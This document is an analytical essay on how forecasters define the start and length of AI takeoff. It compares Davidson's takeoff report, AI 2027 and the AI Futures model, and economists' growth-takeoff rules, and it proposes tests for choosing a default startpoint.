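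This measure estimates how much progress would occur in a fixed period of one year and has no capability endpoint, so it can't be compared directly with the one-year median in *AI 2027*. The comparison would first require an estimate of how many years of ordinary progress separate a fully automated laboratory from superintelligence.

The two groups also use different evidence. Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on past gains in algorithmic efficiency (how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance), and express those gains as extra parallel workers. The AI Futures Project thinks research taste is a much more natural unit, because it expects better choices of experiments to drive an intelligence explosion. However, researchers have measured algorithmic efficiency for years and have much less data on research taste, so neither approach is clearly better.

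Some people use "takeoff" to mean the startpoint itself. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, describe AI takeoff as the full automation of AI work. A median date for takeoff in this sense gives no information about how long the period after it will last.

### Why the feedback loop matters

A large advantage of these startpoints is that they mark a change in what limits progress. As long as people do part of the research, they limit its speed, no matter how good AI is at the rest. Once AI does all the research, improvements in AI improve the research, which leads to further improvements in AI.

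The change could also happen entirely inside a company. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips take a long time to produce at scale. Their forecast assumes that nobody increases the computing power used in training. So a company could go from a superhuman coder to superintelligence without buying more chips for training, selling a new product or affecting any economic statistic. If that takes a year, a government that waits for 5% growth in world output could miss the whole takeoff.

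Starting takeoff at the full automation of AI research also separates two problems for anyone planning a response. Before that point, human researchers still direct the work and can at least try to understand it. Afterwards, they may have to rely on AI systems to explain what other AI systems are doing. The time between full automation and superintelligence therefore roughly measures how long a company has to notice that something is wrong with the systems doing its research.

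These are good reasons to track the automation of AI research, but weaker reasons to choose any exact startpoint, because the feedback loop closes gradually. The AI Futures Project uses the same formulas in all three stages of its model and treats the milestones as points where new dynamics emerge, so little changes between the day before the automated coder arrives and the day after. In Davidson's model, by contrast, several growth rates switch on the same day, at wake-up.

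### Acceleration before the startpoint

The *AI 2027* forecast starts takeoff when software progress is already five times as fast as it would be without AI. Its takeoff length therefore excludes the earlier speedup. A definition that covered the whole acceleration would start earlier and give a longer takeoff.

The August 2026 update makes it possible to estimate how much longer. The AI Futures Project has a simple way to date the automated coder from the speed-up that AI gives to coding. It takes the speed-up, subtracts one so that no effect counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals:

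**time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up at automated coder − 1) ÷ (speed-up today − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20 at the automated coder. These put the automated coder 5 × log₂(19) months away, or about 21 months. If takeoff then lasts the 1.5 years that Gan uses, a forecaster who starts counting at the automated coder reports 18 months, while one who starts at today's twofold speed-up reports 39 months, more than twice as long.

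The forecasters had to correct their model because they think AI is starting to speed up research noticeably. They had been assuming that current progress is about as fast as it would be if people did all the work, which they called "increasingly false" in August 2026. Keeping that assumption would have made their predicted date for the automated coder too early.

Any startpoint in a gradual process has this problem, including Davidson's 20% of tasks, which also falls during an acceleration. But the problem matters more for the later startpoint, the automation of AI research, because most of its appeal is that it seems to mark a natural break. If the speed-up grows smoothly from 2 to 20 and beyond, choosing 20 is nearly as arbitrary as choosing 20% of tasks.

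AI might also acquire research skills in a different order from the one the models assume. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or very close to one, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hardest for AI. If coding is the last research skill AI acquires, AI research will already be fully automated when a takeoff defined from the superhuman coder begins. That takeoff would look very short because the definition leaves out most of the automation.

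### What outsiders can observe

People outside a company can't see how far it has automated its own research, because they don't know how many AI agents it runs, how much of its computing power those agents use, or whether it would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

Even the company would have trouble measuring the speed-up. *AI 2027* defines it as the number of weeks the company would need, without any AI released after 2024, to make the progress it makes in one week with AI. No company stops using newer AI to measure this, and researchers become less willing to work without AI as it gets more useful. A METR study found that AI made coding between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thinks these figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

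Surveys avoid this problem, but respondents may misjudge AI's effect. Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made their coding 1.25 times as fast in September 2025 and four times as fast in April 2026. The AI Futures Project thinks that employees probably overestimate the effect, but argues that the trend is still informative unless the bias has grown. The two figures are not very comparable, though, because the first is a median from a sample selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

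The date of the startpoint depends heavily on the estimate of the current speed-up. With Kokotajlo's other figures, a speed-up of 1.04 puts the automated coder about 44 months away, and a speed-up of four puts it 13 months away.

Outsiders have some indirect evidence. METR estimates the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, and AI companies' revenue is at least partly public. The AI Futures Project now uses both, along with coding speed-ups, to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, and it found that the three methods give quite similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but each method requires a guess about what level corresponds to an automated coder. The same people made all three guesses, though they say they tried not to look at the results before guessing.

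Task length is especially hard to convert into a date. METR reports that one setting in the AI Futures Model could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The setting controls whether each doubling of task length gets easier than the last. Measuring revenue requires the least information from inside the laboratories, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers.

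The automation of AI research can still be a useful startpoint for takeoff. A regulator could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, and could have auditors check the reports. Until that happens, the public may learn of the event months later, from a company with reasons to announce it early or keep it quiet.

### The 2026 dispute over whether takeoff has begun

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Recursive self-improvement means AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. His statement implies an early startpoint, reached once AI contributes substantially to developing its successors. It doesn't imply that AI has replaced the researchers or that progress will keep accelerating.

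Some researchers use an even lower threshold. Forethought uses the acronym ASARA for AI systems that can fully automate AI research and development. At least one interview study has since used it for systems that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models. AI coding tools already do that, so two people could agree about what AI can do and still disagree about whether ASARA exists.

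Anthropic's test is more demanding than Amodei's statement. To pass it, AI has to cause a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic employees' reports that they code four times as fast don't meet this standard. In the *AI 2027* forecast, it takes a 100-fold speed-up in coding to make overall progress five times as fast.

The word "sustained" also makes the test harder. Forethought's models use *r* for the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.6, and AI doubles the rate of research but then stops improving, software eventually gets 1.6 extra doublings and then returns to its old growth rate. To keep progress twice as fast, AI has to add more and more research effort. The timelines model for *AI 2027* mistakenly made the implicit assumption that a permanent twofold boost to research would permanently double the growth rate.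 Correcting this was one reason the AI Futures Project later moved its dates back.

Tom Cunningham and his co-authors argue that the feedback loops are too weak to sustain acceleration. For them, takeoff would start when AI contributes enough to research to keep progress speeding up without ever-larger inputs from people. Their argument and Amodei's claim that AI is helping to build its successors could both be true. Most of the disagreement about whether takeoff has begun comes from their different startpoints.

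One AI researcher suggested in early 2026 that takeoff might have begun even by the more demanding standard. If AI were already doubling the speed of research at the most advanced laboratory, and *r* were 1.6, research labour would grow about a thousandfold in 12 months and a millionfold in 19, according to Forethought's online calculator. The researcher considered both inputs high but plausible. He equated the millionfold increase with six years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, so progress over the 19 months would average a little under four times that pace.

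Another participant objected that the calculator assumes AI research is already fully automated when the count starts. The researcher replied that the underlying equations are general enough to use before that point. The calculation therefore applies to 2026 only if partial automation can start takeoff, which depends on the definition of takeoff as well as on the model. The researcher also said his own median for the speed-up was below two, so he was describing a possibility he couldn't rule out.

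Other forecasts put the startpoint in the future. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), a September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers cites tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. A forecaster who used that startpoint would put takeoff more than a year and a half away. Takeoff also hadn't begun by August 2026 under the AI Futures Project's definition. Its forecasters thought progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and at 75% of that pace the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

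Part of the dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on a startpoint. Cunningham and his co-authors think the loops are too weak, while the researcher's calculation depends on them being strong, and they cannot both be right about the same laboratory at the same time. Critics of the calculation pointed out that a rapidly growing speed-up should have made METR's measurements of task length rise faster than their earlier trend. The researcher answered that the measurements may not be precise enough to show this, or that AI's help may have replaced one-off gains from a training method as those gains ran out. Better measurements of how much AI speeds up research, repeated every few months with the same method, would help show which explanation is right.

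## What goes wrong when one report uses several definitions

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer asks Davidson to be clear and consistent about "startpoint" and "takeoff", and to point out every departure from his usual definitions. "Don't expect the reader to keep track of this stuff," the reviewer adds. The suggestion to start takeoff at wake-up was an aside within this request. The reviewer's example is a passage on how takeoff speed can differ between domains, which measured takeoff by doubling ratios, while most of the draft measured it in years.

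Switching from a definition based on years to one based on doubling ratios can reverse a comparison. Suppose the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, while world output doubles in 24 years and then in six. If takeoff speed is the ratio of each doubling time to the next, output has the faster takeoff, with a ratio of four against two for algorithms. But the algorithms double three times in 21 months, while output takes 30 years to double twice. A reader who still has years in mind would wrongly conclude that output leaves people less time.

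The review is unsigned and undated, but David Schneider-Joseph probably wrote it. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson thanks him for suggesting a picture of AI as a tide rising over a landscape of tasks, which the review also recommends. The 2025 update of the Full Takeoff Model credits him with a comparison of two kinds of neural network that the review works through in detail. The review probably dates from late 2022 or early 2023, since it cites papers from July 2022 and treats publication of the report as undecided.

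The reviewer lists the request under clarity and organisation, separately from the criticisms graded by severity. But definitions also matter to one of the high-severity criticisms, that Davidson may be underestimating the effective FLOP gap. The reviewer describes the gap as the distance between the easiest economically useful task for AI and the hardest, whereas Davidson's gap starts at 20% of tasks and so leaves out the easiest fifth.

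The reviewer is most persuaded by evidence that language models seem likely to solve some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. This is a reasonable lower bound on the distance from easiest to hardest, but not on Davidson's gap, because some of that distance may fall below the 20% mark. The 2025 update puts two orders of magnitude between 1% and 20%. So part of this disagreement may be about the startpoint, even though the reviewer had read Davidson's section on the gap closely.

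### The definitions in Davidson's materials

In the abstract of his 2023 summary, Davidson defines takeoff by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate. Two sentences later he estimates the gap between AI that could readily *perform* 20% of them and AI that could perform them all. His longer report and slides contain further differences:

| What differs | One version | Another version | Warning where the figures appear |
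|---|---|---|---|
| What AI must be able to do | Perform the tasks (the gap in the summary) | Automate the tasks (the results, and the gap in the slides) | Yes, repeatedly |
| Growth rates that mark takeoff | 5% to 20% (longer report) | 5% to 30% (summary) | None |
| Economic value that marks the start | $5 trillion a year (longer report) | $10 trillion a year (summary) | None |
| Weights for tasks | People's pay in 2020 (longer report) | Share of output in 2022 (slides) | None |

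The first difference usually changes the results by less than a year, and the second could matter about as much. If the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage each year, going from 5% to 30% takes about 1.3 times as long as going from 5% to 20% (ln(6) ÷ ln(4)). The median of 2.4 years for the shorter range would become about 3.1 years for the longer one.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, $5 trillion is what AI actually adds to GDP when its impact becomes significant, while the $10 trillion in the summary is what AI could add if companies used it wherever it was profitable. An author could reasonably set different thresholds for impact and capability. But by Davidson's conversion, $5 trillion corresponds to 10% of cognitive tasks, and a reader who took it as the startpoint of his main measure would start counting too early. In the toy model where progress speeds up as AI takes over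 more tasks, this would add about ten months to a three-year takeoff.

Updating the weights from 2020 to 2022 probably changes little, because the mix of work in an economy shifts slowly. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* switch from weighting tasks by pay to weighting them by output, which might matter more. Only about half of world output goes to workers, so a task that needs expensive equipment could account for a larger share of output than of pay.

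Davidson does warn readers about his main measure. Five footnotes in the summary explain the difference between performing tasks and automating them, and another contrasts his takeoff with Bostrom's. In the longer report he states in bold that every percentage of tasks uses 2020 weights, and says he means "readily" even where he leaves the word out. The unexplained differences are mostly in secondary measures, which readers have less reason to check.

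Some other differences do not come from definitions. Davidson's summary gives a median takeoff of 2.9 years and a median date of 2043 for full automation, while *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 3.6 years and 2045. Both takeoff figures use the same definition, so they most likely come from different versions of the simulation. The summary also gives both 11 and 12.5 years as the 90th percentile. It estimates that unlimited AGIs would raise GDP about sixfold without more equipment, while the longer report gives fourfold.

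At least one figure in the summary seems to be a mistake. It says that if AGI takes 1e36 FLOP to train and the largest training run so far used 3e24, the gap must be smaller than 7.5 orders of magnitude. The correct limit is 11.5, which the longer report rounds to 12. Davidson then says that the weakness of current AI lowers the limit to nine, which makes sense only if it started above nine.

These problems need different remedies. A version number would explain the difference between 2.9 and 3.6 years, a correction would fix the 7.5, and the two ranges of growth rates need separate names. Otherwise, a reader might think 2.9 and 3.6 years reflect different definitions, or dismiss the difference between the 20% and 30% growth rates as a typo.

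In one case, inconsistent numbers make it unclear whether two definitions of the end of takeoff differ at all. The summary estimates that the world could run about ten trillion AGIs by the time someone trains the first one. If so, takeoff ends on the same day whether the endpoint is the first AGI or the capacity to run ten billion of them. But according to a footnote in the longer report, the world would be "not too far off" being able to run one billion, and reaching ten billion typically takes up to two more years.

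### From tasks to jobs

Davidson's startpoint is AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. Many people know his forecast from *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, in which the blogger Scott Alexander describes the startpoint as AI that can do "20% of all human jobs". He later describes takeoff as going from 20% of the economy to 100%.

AI can take over a whole job only if it can do all of the job's tasks, so it could do a fifth of the tasks in every job without being able to replace anyone. Davidson cites a finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations.

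A simple calculation shows how much this could change the length of takeoff. Suppose every job consists of five equally important tasks, and whether AI can do one of them says nothing about whether it can do the others. If AI can do a share *f* of all tasks, it can do every task in a share *f*⁵ of jobs. Then:

***f*⁵ = 0.2, so *f* ≈ 0.72**

In the same toy model, with five tasks per job, AI can do 20% of jobs only once it can do 72% of tasks. If takeoff measured by tasks lasts three years, AI passes 72% about four months before the end, so takeoff measured by jobs lasts about four months, even though the technology is the same. With two tasks per job, the job-based takeoff would last about 17 months.

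The assumption of independence exaggerates the effect. Tasks within a job tend to resemble each other, so AI would probably learn many of them at about the same time. If it always learned all of a job's tasks together, the two measures would agree. With five-task jobs, the true figure would lie somewhere between four months and three years, and Alexander's readers can't work out the exact figure from a percentage of jobs.

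Describing the startpoint as "20% of the economy" also raises it. A fifth of world GDP is about $20 trillion a year, while Davidson's figure is a fifth of workers' pay, or about $10 trillion.

Replacing tasks with jobs makes takeoff start later, but Alexander's explanation of "can automate" makes it start earlier. He takes the phrase to mean that an AI is theoretically smart enough to do the work, even if companies haven't yet made the adjustments needed to use it. Davidson allows companies one year for those adjustments, so an AI that could do a fifth of all work only after a decade of reorganisation would meet Alexander's definition but not Davidson's. Alexander reports the same three years despite both changes to the startpoint.

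He also writes that the forecast would worry him less if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs. Davidson thought AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks at the time, so by his definition takeoff was still some way from starting.

Alexander does keep the weighting by economic value, and "jobs" is an easier word for a general reader than "cognitive tasks". Some of Davidson's own materials also encourage the looser reading. His slides refer to "economic tasks", and *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents the question as how long the economy takes to go from partial to total automation.

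### What "slow takeoff" can mean

People also use "slow takeoff" in several senses, so a takeoff lasting five years can be slow for one author and not for another:

| Source | What makes takeoff slow | Can a five-year takeoff be slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | It takes decades or centuries to go from human-level AI to superintelligence | No |
| Christiano | World output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling | Yes |
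| Davidson, measuring years | Takeoff lasts about 50 years, while a fast one lasts about a month | Unclear |
| Davidson, measuring doubling ratios | Each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before | Yes |
| The 2025 update, in its caveats | AI improves continuously instead of jumping | Yes |

Both of Davidson's meanings come from the same chapter of the *Takeoff speeds report*. If world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, each doubling time is twice the next, so takeoff is slow by his thresholds. But the three doublings take seven years, which is much closer to a month than to 50 years.

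Christiano's meaning of "slow takeoff" is common among people who forecast AI. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo says it has "received a lot of uptake". But the ordinary sense of "slow" is closer to Bostrom's, so a minister might conclude that there are decades to prepare.

According to Alexander's review, Davidson thinks "slow takeoff" is the wrong name for what he predicts and prefers to give a length in years. Alexander compares the prediction to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but still terrifying. He also notes that a "slow" takeoff is in one sense faster than a "fast" one, because in his diagram AI is more advanced at every date on the slow path. Giving a number of years avoids this confusion, as long as the report also states the startpoint and endpoint.

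The labels "aggressive" and "conservative" cause similar trouble, because a wider gap can make AGI arrive earlier or later, depending on what the model holds fixed. In Davidson's model, the user sets how much effective compute AGI needs, so widening the gap lowers the amount that the 20% AI needs. The 20% AI then arrives earlier and speeds up research, which brings AGI sooner even though takeoff is slower. The 2025 update instead fixes what AI could do in 2024, so widening the gap raises the amount that AGI needs, from 1e33 to 1e35 in the conservative scenario, and AGI comes later.

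The same change therefore has opposite effects on the date of AGI, depending on which end of the gap the forecaster holds fixed. Davidson's reviewer asked him to explain this counter-intuitive effect wherever it arises. His summary explains it in two footnotes, and the update also has a footnote on it.

### Slow before AGI and fast after it

The 2025 update predicts that takeoff from today's AI systems to AGI will probably be slow, and that takeoff from AGI to superintelligence will probably be fast. The predictions are consistent because they cover different periods. People and their investments drive most of the progress in the first period, and AI drives most of it in the second.

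But by default, the update uses "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from automating 20% of tasks to 100%, which is neither of the two periods in the prediction. In its central scenario, AI can automate 2.5% of AI research tasks in late 2024, 20% by the end of 2026 and all of them by the end of 2028. The "slow" takeoff from today's AI thus lasts about four years, but takeoff by the default definition lasts about two, less than half of Davidson's median of 4.3 years for the same range of research tasks. A reader who read "slow" takeoff using the default definition would think the update predicts a slower takeoff than Davidson does, when it predicts a faster one.

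The boundary between the two periods also moves. The update uses "takeoff from AGI to ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for the two years around full automation. One of those years comes before AGI, so adding the two periods together would count that year twice. Effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude over the two years, about three-quarters of that after full automation. The remaining 2.5 or so orders of magnitude come in the year before, at more than twice the recent annual rate, so growth is already fast in the last year of the slow period.

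Davidson's two periods have a different problem, because he uses a different rate of software progress for each. For the years before AGI, he makes what he calls a conservative assumption that algorithmic efficiency would double every 2.5 years at the recent pace. In his argument that superintelligence will follow AGI within a year, he uses a rate of one doubling a year. If progress then became ten times as fast, the first doubling after AGI would take about five weeks starting from the one-year rate, but three months from the 2.5-year rate.

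Davidson says the evidence on software progress is very uncertain, and either rate is defensible. But some of the contrast between a takeoff that takes years before AGI and one that takes months after it comes from changing the rate. Using the yearly rate throughout would shorten the period before AGI, and using the 2.5-year rate throughout would lengthen the period after it.

### Research tasks in, the whole economy out

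Mixing definitions can also change a model's output. The 2025 update estimates how much effective compute AI would need to automate the whole economy, but starts from the share of AI research tasks that AI could automate in 2024.

It puts the best AI systems of late 2024 at about 1e27 effective FLOP and assumes that they could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. It takes the gap from 1% to 100% of tasks as six orders of magnitude, two of them below 20%. If each doubling of the share below 20% takes the same amount of effective compute, the calculation runs:

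gap from 1% to 2.5% = 2 × ln(2.5) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 0.6 orders of magnitude

gap from 2.5% to 100% = 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 orders of magnitude

effective compute for 100% = 1e27 × 10^5.4 ≈ 2.5e32

This is close to the update's figure of about 2e32. But the 2.5% refers to AI research, and the update uses the result as the requirement for automating all economic tasks. In Davidson's model, AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. If an AI able to automate 2.5% of research could automate only 1% of the economy, all six orders of magnitude would remain, and the requirement would be 1e33, five times the update's figure.

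A factor of five is about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The delay this causes depends on how fast effective compute grows:

| Growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Delay to full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 12-fold a year | Recent trend in the update | 8 months |
| 5.6-fold a year | The update's slower rates for the early 2030s | 11 months |
| 2.5-fold a year | Original version of the Full Takeoff Model | 21 months |

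The update's results give a similar answer. With faster growth in effective compute but Davidson's original requirement of 1e36, the model predicts full automation in late 2034. Lowering the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, to 2e32, brings this forward six years, to late 2028. At that rate, a difference of 0.7 orders of magnitude would shift the date by about 14 months.

Equating 2.5% of research with 1% of the economy may overstate the economic figure. The model's wake-up point is set at 20% of research and 6% of the economy. At that ratio, 2.5% of research would correspond to only 0.75% of the economy, and the requirement would be somewhat above 1e33.

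The update acknowledges that research and the economy differ, but gives a reason to expect the difference to matter little. Once AI has fully automated research, effective compute grows by six or seven orders of magnitude within a year, so AI would cover the missing 0.7 in about six weeks. The update also notes that the scenarios leave out AI's help with research in the early years, and that including that help would make the dates earlier and partly cancel the error.

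This is a good defence of the date of full automation, but it depends on the model's prediction of an explosion in software progress. If research is fully automated at 2e32, the economy would follow soon afterwards, and the delays in the table would apply only if AI did little to speed up its own development. A forecaster who doubts the predicted explosion can't use this defence to dismiss the delays.

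The substitution also makes the simulation automate research too early. The update enters 2e32 as the requirement for AGI, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks. The model then sets a lower requirement for research, because it assumes research is easier to automate. But 2e32 was already an estimate for automating research, so the model counts the relative ease of research twice.

The defence doesn't help with earlier milestones either. In the update's central scenario, AI can automate 20% or more of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, but the update's conclusion describes 2026 as a year with "30% cognitive automation". By Davidson's conversion, 30% of all cognitive tasks would be worth about $15 trillion a year. An AI that could automate 20% of research, and therefore 6% of the economy, could do work worth about $3 trillion. A government planning for unemployment or tax revenue in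 2026 would need to know which figure was meant.

### The case for several measures

A report can reasonably use more than one definition. Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that there are several reasons to care about takeoff speed and several reasonable ways to measure it. Someone worried about warning signs might measure the time from the first AI that blatantly seeks power to the first that could cause a catastrophe. Someone worried about a sudden shift in military power might measure the time from when world leaders realise what AI can do to when AI gives somebody a decisive advantage. The share of cognitive tasks that AI can automate doesn't directly measure either interval.

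Takeoff may also proceed differently in different domains, which a single figure would hide. The passage the reviewer criticised was about these differences. Davidson suggests that a shortage of equipment might hold back technological progress, but AGI could still give its owner a huge military advantage. He also suggests that regulation might keep AI out of ordinary goods and services but not out of software research.

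Using several measures can also show when a conclusion depends on the choice of measure. In Christiano's comment on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, for example, the result of applying his own rule depends on how output is valued. An author who reported only one valuation would seem more certain than the evidence allows.

The reviewer objects to changing definitions without telling the reader, not to using several. The reviewer also suggests that Davidson repeat his analysis with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2000 or 2010, to see whether the results depend on an arbitrary choice of year. That would add definitions to the report.

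Each measure needs its own name, and the author should show how to convert between them where possible. Simulations make this fairly easy because each one can record the share of tasks, the growth of output and the number of AGIs the world could run. A reader who prefers one startpoint can then look up the other measures at that moment.

A single conversion factor between AI research and the economy won't always be enough, because the ratio changes with the level of automation. In Davidson's work, automating 20% of the economy might correspond to automating 40% of AI research, a ratio of two. At wake-up, the figures are 6% and 20%, a ratio of more than three, and by full automation the ratio is one. An author who moves between the two therefore needs to give a conversion for each level, since using the same one throughout would produce new errors.

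Some measures can't yet be converted. Davidson says his framework doesn't straightforwardly predict when world leaders will realise that AI is transformative, or when AI will give somebody a decisive advantage. To predict either event, a forecaster would first have to guess what share of tasks, rate of growth or number of AGIs corresponds to it. A report can still discuss periods defined by these events, but it shouldn't apply the three-year figure to them without stating that guess.

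## How to state and justify a default startpoint

An author who uses several measures of takeoff still needs a default startpoint, which applies wherever the text doesn't name another. Economists had a similar problem decades earlier in trying to identify when poor countries "take off" into lasting growth.

### How economists dated national take-offs

In *The Five Stages of Growth*, Rostow (1960) placed every society in one of five stages: traditional society, the preconditions for take-off, take-off, the drive to maturity and high mass consumption. In the take-off stage, a society overcomes the obstacles to steady growth. Rostow dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, according to *Historical growth modelling*. In *Notes on the Take-Off*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1963) regretted that Rostow had not spelled out what distinguishes modern growth from traditional growth.

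Later economists wrote numerical rules based on growth in output per person. *Growth Accelerations* (Hausmann, Pritchett and Rodrik, 2004) looked for sharp rises in growth from any starting level. *Takeoffs* (Aizenman and Spiegel, 2007) considered only countries coming out of stagnation, and contrasted its rule with a stricter one by William Easterly.

| Rule | Growth before | Growth after | Result |
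|---|---|---|---|
| Easterly | Between −0.5% and 0.5% a year | Permanently above 1.5% | 9 takeoffs in 127 countries |
| Aizenman and Spiegel | Below 1% for five years | Above 3% for at least five years, within ten years of the stagnation | 131 takeoffs after 241 periods of stagnation |
| Hausmann and colleagues | Any rate | At least 3.5%, and at least two percentage points higher than before, for eight years | 83 accelerations in 110 countries |

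Easterly concluded that takeoffs are rare and the other two teams found them common, but they were counting different events. For example, China's growth rose from 4.2% to 8.0% around 1990. This counts as an acceleration under the third rule but not as a takeoff under the other two, because China had not been stagnating.

The third rule also leaves out some successful countries. SUERF's *A new approach for identifying growth accelerations* notes that India has had no acceleration under this rule since the early 1990s, despite its impressive growth, because its growth rate never rose by two points for eight years. Similarly, a forecaster who defined the start of AI takeoff by a sudden jump could miss a steady rise.

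The economists also disagreed about causes. Hausmann and colleagues found that accelerations tend to come with rising investment, but Jones and Olken, in *The Anatomy of Start-Stop Growth*, found that investment plays a negligible role. Aizenman and Spiegel found that countries open to trade were more likely to take off, whereas Hausmann and colleagues found that most economic reforms do not produce an acceleration. Aizenman and Spiegel attribute their different results partly to their definition of takeoff, which they call somewhat arbitrary and do not claim is better. Another difference is that they measured whether a country was open, while Hausmann and colleagues measured whether it had recently opened up.

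Numerical rules made disagreements possible to check, though they did not produce agreement. Xu (2011), in *Good Estimation or Good Luck?*, repeated the analysis of the 83 accelerations and argued that its results were fragile when the sample or the measures changed. That check would not have been possible with Rostow's description of a society overcoming its obstacles.

### Five tests for a startpoint

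A forecaster can do better than choosing a number and calling it arbitrary. A good default startpoint should pass five tests:

1. **It bears on the decision the report informs.** Davidson notes that a slow takeoff gives early AI time to change the balance between attack and defence in cyber security. A planner worried about this needs to know when AI starts to affect cyber security, which could be long before it affects world output.
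2. **People can observe it, or the author names a proxy.** The *Takeoff speeds report* argues that a view about takeoff can yield predictions about what will happen before AGI, and that forecasters can gain credibility or change their minds depending on the results. This only works if they can tell whether takeoff has started.
3. **One narrow success can't trigger it.** Automated driving alone should not start takeoff. Hausmann and colleagues took a similar precaution when they required output to exceed its earlier peak, so that a recovery from a slump would not count as an acceleration.
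4. **It comes before the effects it should give warning of.** This includes the time needed to confirm it. The eight-year rule can only confirm an acceleration about eight years after it begins. Applied to a three-year AI takeoff, it would confirm the start about five years after the end.
5. **Changing an unrelated model parameter doesn't move it.** Otherwise, two simulations with the same AI can have different startpoints, and a reader may mistake the difference for a finding about AI.

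A startpoint of 5% growth in world output can fail the fifth test. The Full Takeoff Model assumes that output would grow by about 3% a year without further automation by AI, so AI has to add two percentage points. In the simple version of Davidson's model, AI adds about half a point for each 1% of tasks it automates, which puts the startpoint at about 4% of tasks. If a user lowers the assumed 3% to 2%, AI has to add three points, and takeoff starts later, at about 6% of tasks, even though the AI systems are the same.

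The four main candidates do as follows:

| Test | 5% growth in world output | 20% of cognitive tasks | Wake-up | Automation of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears on the decision | Yes, for economic policy | Yes, for safety work | Yes, for government preparation | Yes, for laboratory oversight |
| Observable | Yes, with a delay | Only through a proxy | Yes, if it means a surge in investment | Only with companies' help |
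| Safe from one narrow success | Yes | Yes | No, because one impressive product could set off a surge | No, if coding alone counts |
| Comes before the effects | No | Probably | Yes, for most economic effects | Yes, for the wider economy, but research may already be much faster |
| Unmoved by unrelated parameters | No | Nearly | No, because it moves with assumptions about investors | Yes for a share of tasks, no for a speed-up in research |

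The 20% startpoint does not quite pass the last test, because a user could delay it by reducing the supply of chips, without making any AI system less capable. This rarely matters in Davidson's simulations, and an author can remove the problem by writing "readily perform" instead of "readily automate".

A report could define the startpoint as when AI doubles the speed of AI research, or as when AI does a certain share of research tasks. In the Full Takeoff Model, a shortage of computing power for experiments can slow software research even if AI does the same share of the work. Changing the assumption about that shortage would therefore move a startpoint based on speed, but not one based on the share of tasks.

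### Which startpoint suits which question

No candidate passes every test, so the choice depends on who will use the forecast.

For economic policy, a growth threshold makes sense even though it gives late warning. A finance ministry planning taxes and pensions needs to know how output will change, regardless of what AI could do in principle. It should also track an earlier sign, such as business spending on AI, because by the time statisticians confirm 5% growth, the ministry may have little time to change its plans.

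For safety researchers, a better startpoint is when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, because they can study a system in a laboratory before any company uses it. How much a task pays is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be for AI to do it, so a researcher concerned with one ability, such as deceiving people, should add a startpoint for that ability and look for separate evidence of when AI will reach it.

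Governments that want to prepare laws or emergency plans can use wake-up as the startpoint, provided they define it as a surge in investment of a stated size. That surge has probably already happened, but officials can still use its date to work out how much of the expected time has passed.

For laboratory oversight, the best startpoint is a stated level of automation in AI research. One option is the automated coder in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which marks the full automation of coding. But this may come well before AI can do the rest of the research. One reason, according to Davidson's reviewer, is that computers can sometimes check automatically whether code is correct, which lets developers generate as much training data for coding as they like. A regulator might therefore do better to set a threshold for the whole research process.

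Davidson's report has readers in all four groups. For a general report like his, 20% of cognitive tasks is the best default startpoint because a proxy, such as a yearly test on a pay-weighted sample of small tasks, can reduce its main weakness, which is that nobody can observe it directly. Wake-up, which the reviewer tentatively suggested, would make the length of takeoff depend on how quickly investors react.

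### A definition that a report could adopt

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* was "fairly confused" by Davidson's draft until they had read the long summary and tried the interactive model. They asked for more specific definitions at the beginning, and felt that each section worked from a slightly different conceptual framework. One paragraph near the start of a report could prevent much of this:

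> The startpoint is the first date on which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in the world economy, and the endpoint is the first date on which it could readily automate 100% of them, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020. Takeoff length is the time between the two dates within a single simulation, and the median takeoff length covers only simulations that reach the endpoint by 2100. All results come from version 1.0 of the model.

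The author should also define "cognitive task" and "readily automate" beside this paragraph, and name the proxy for the startpoint.

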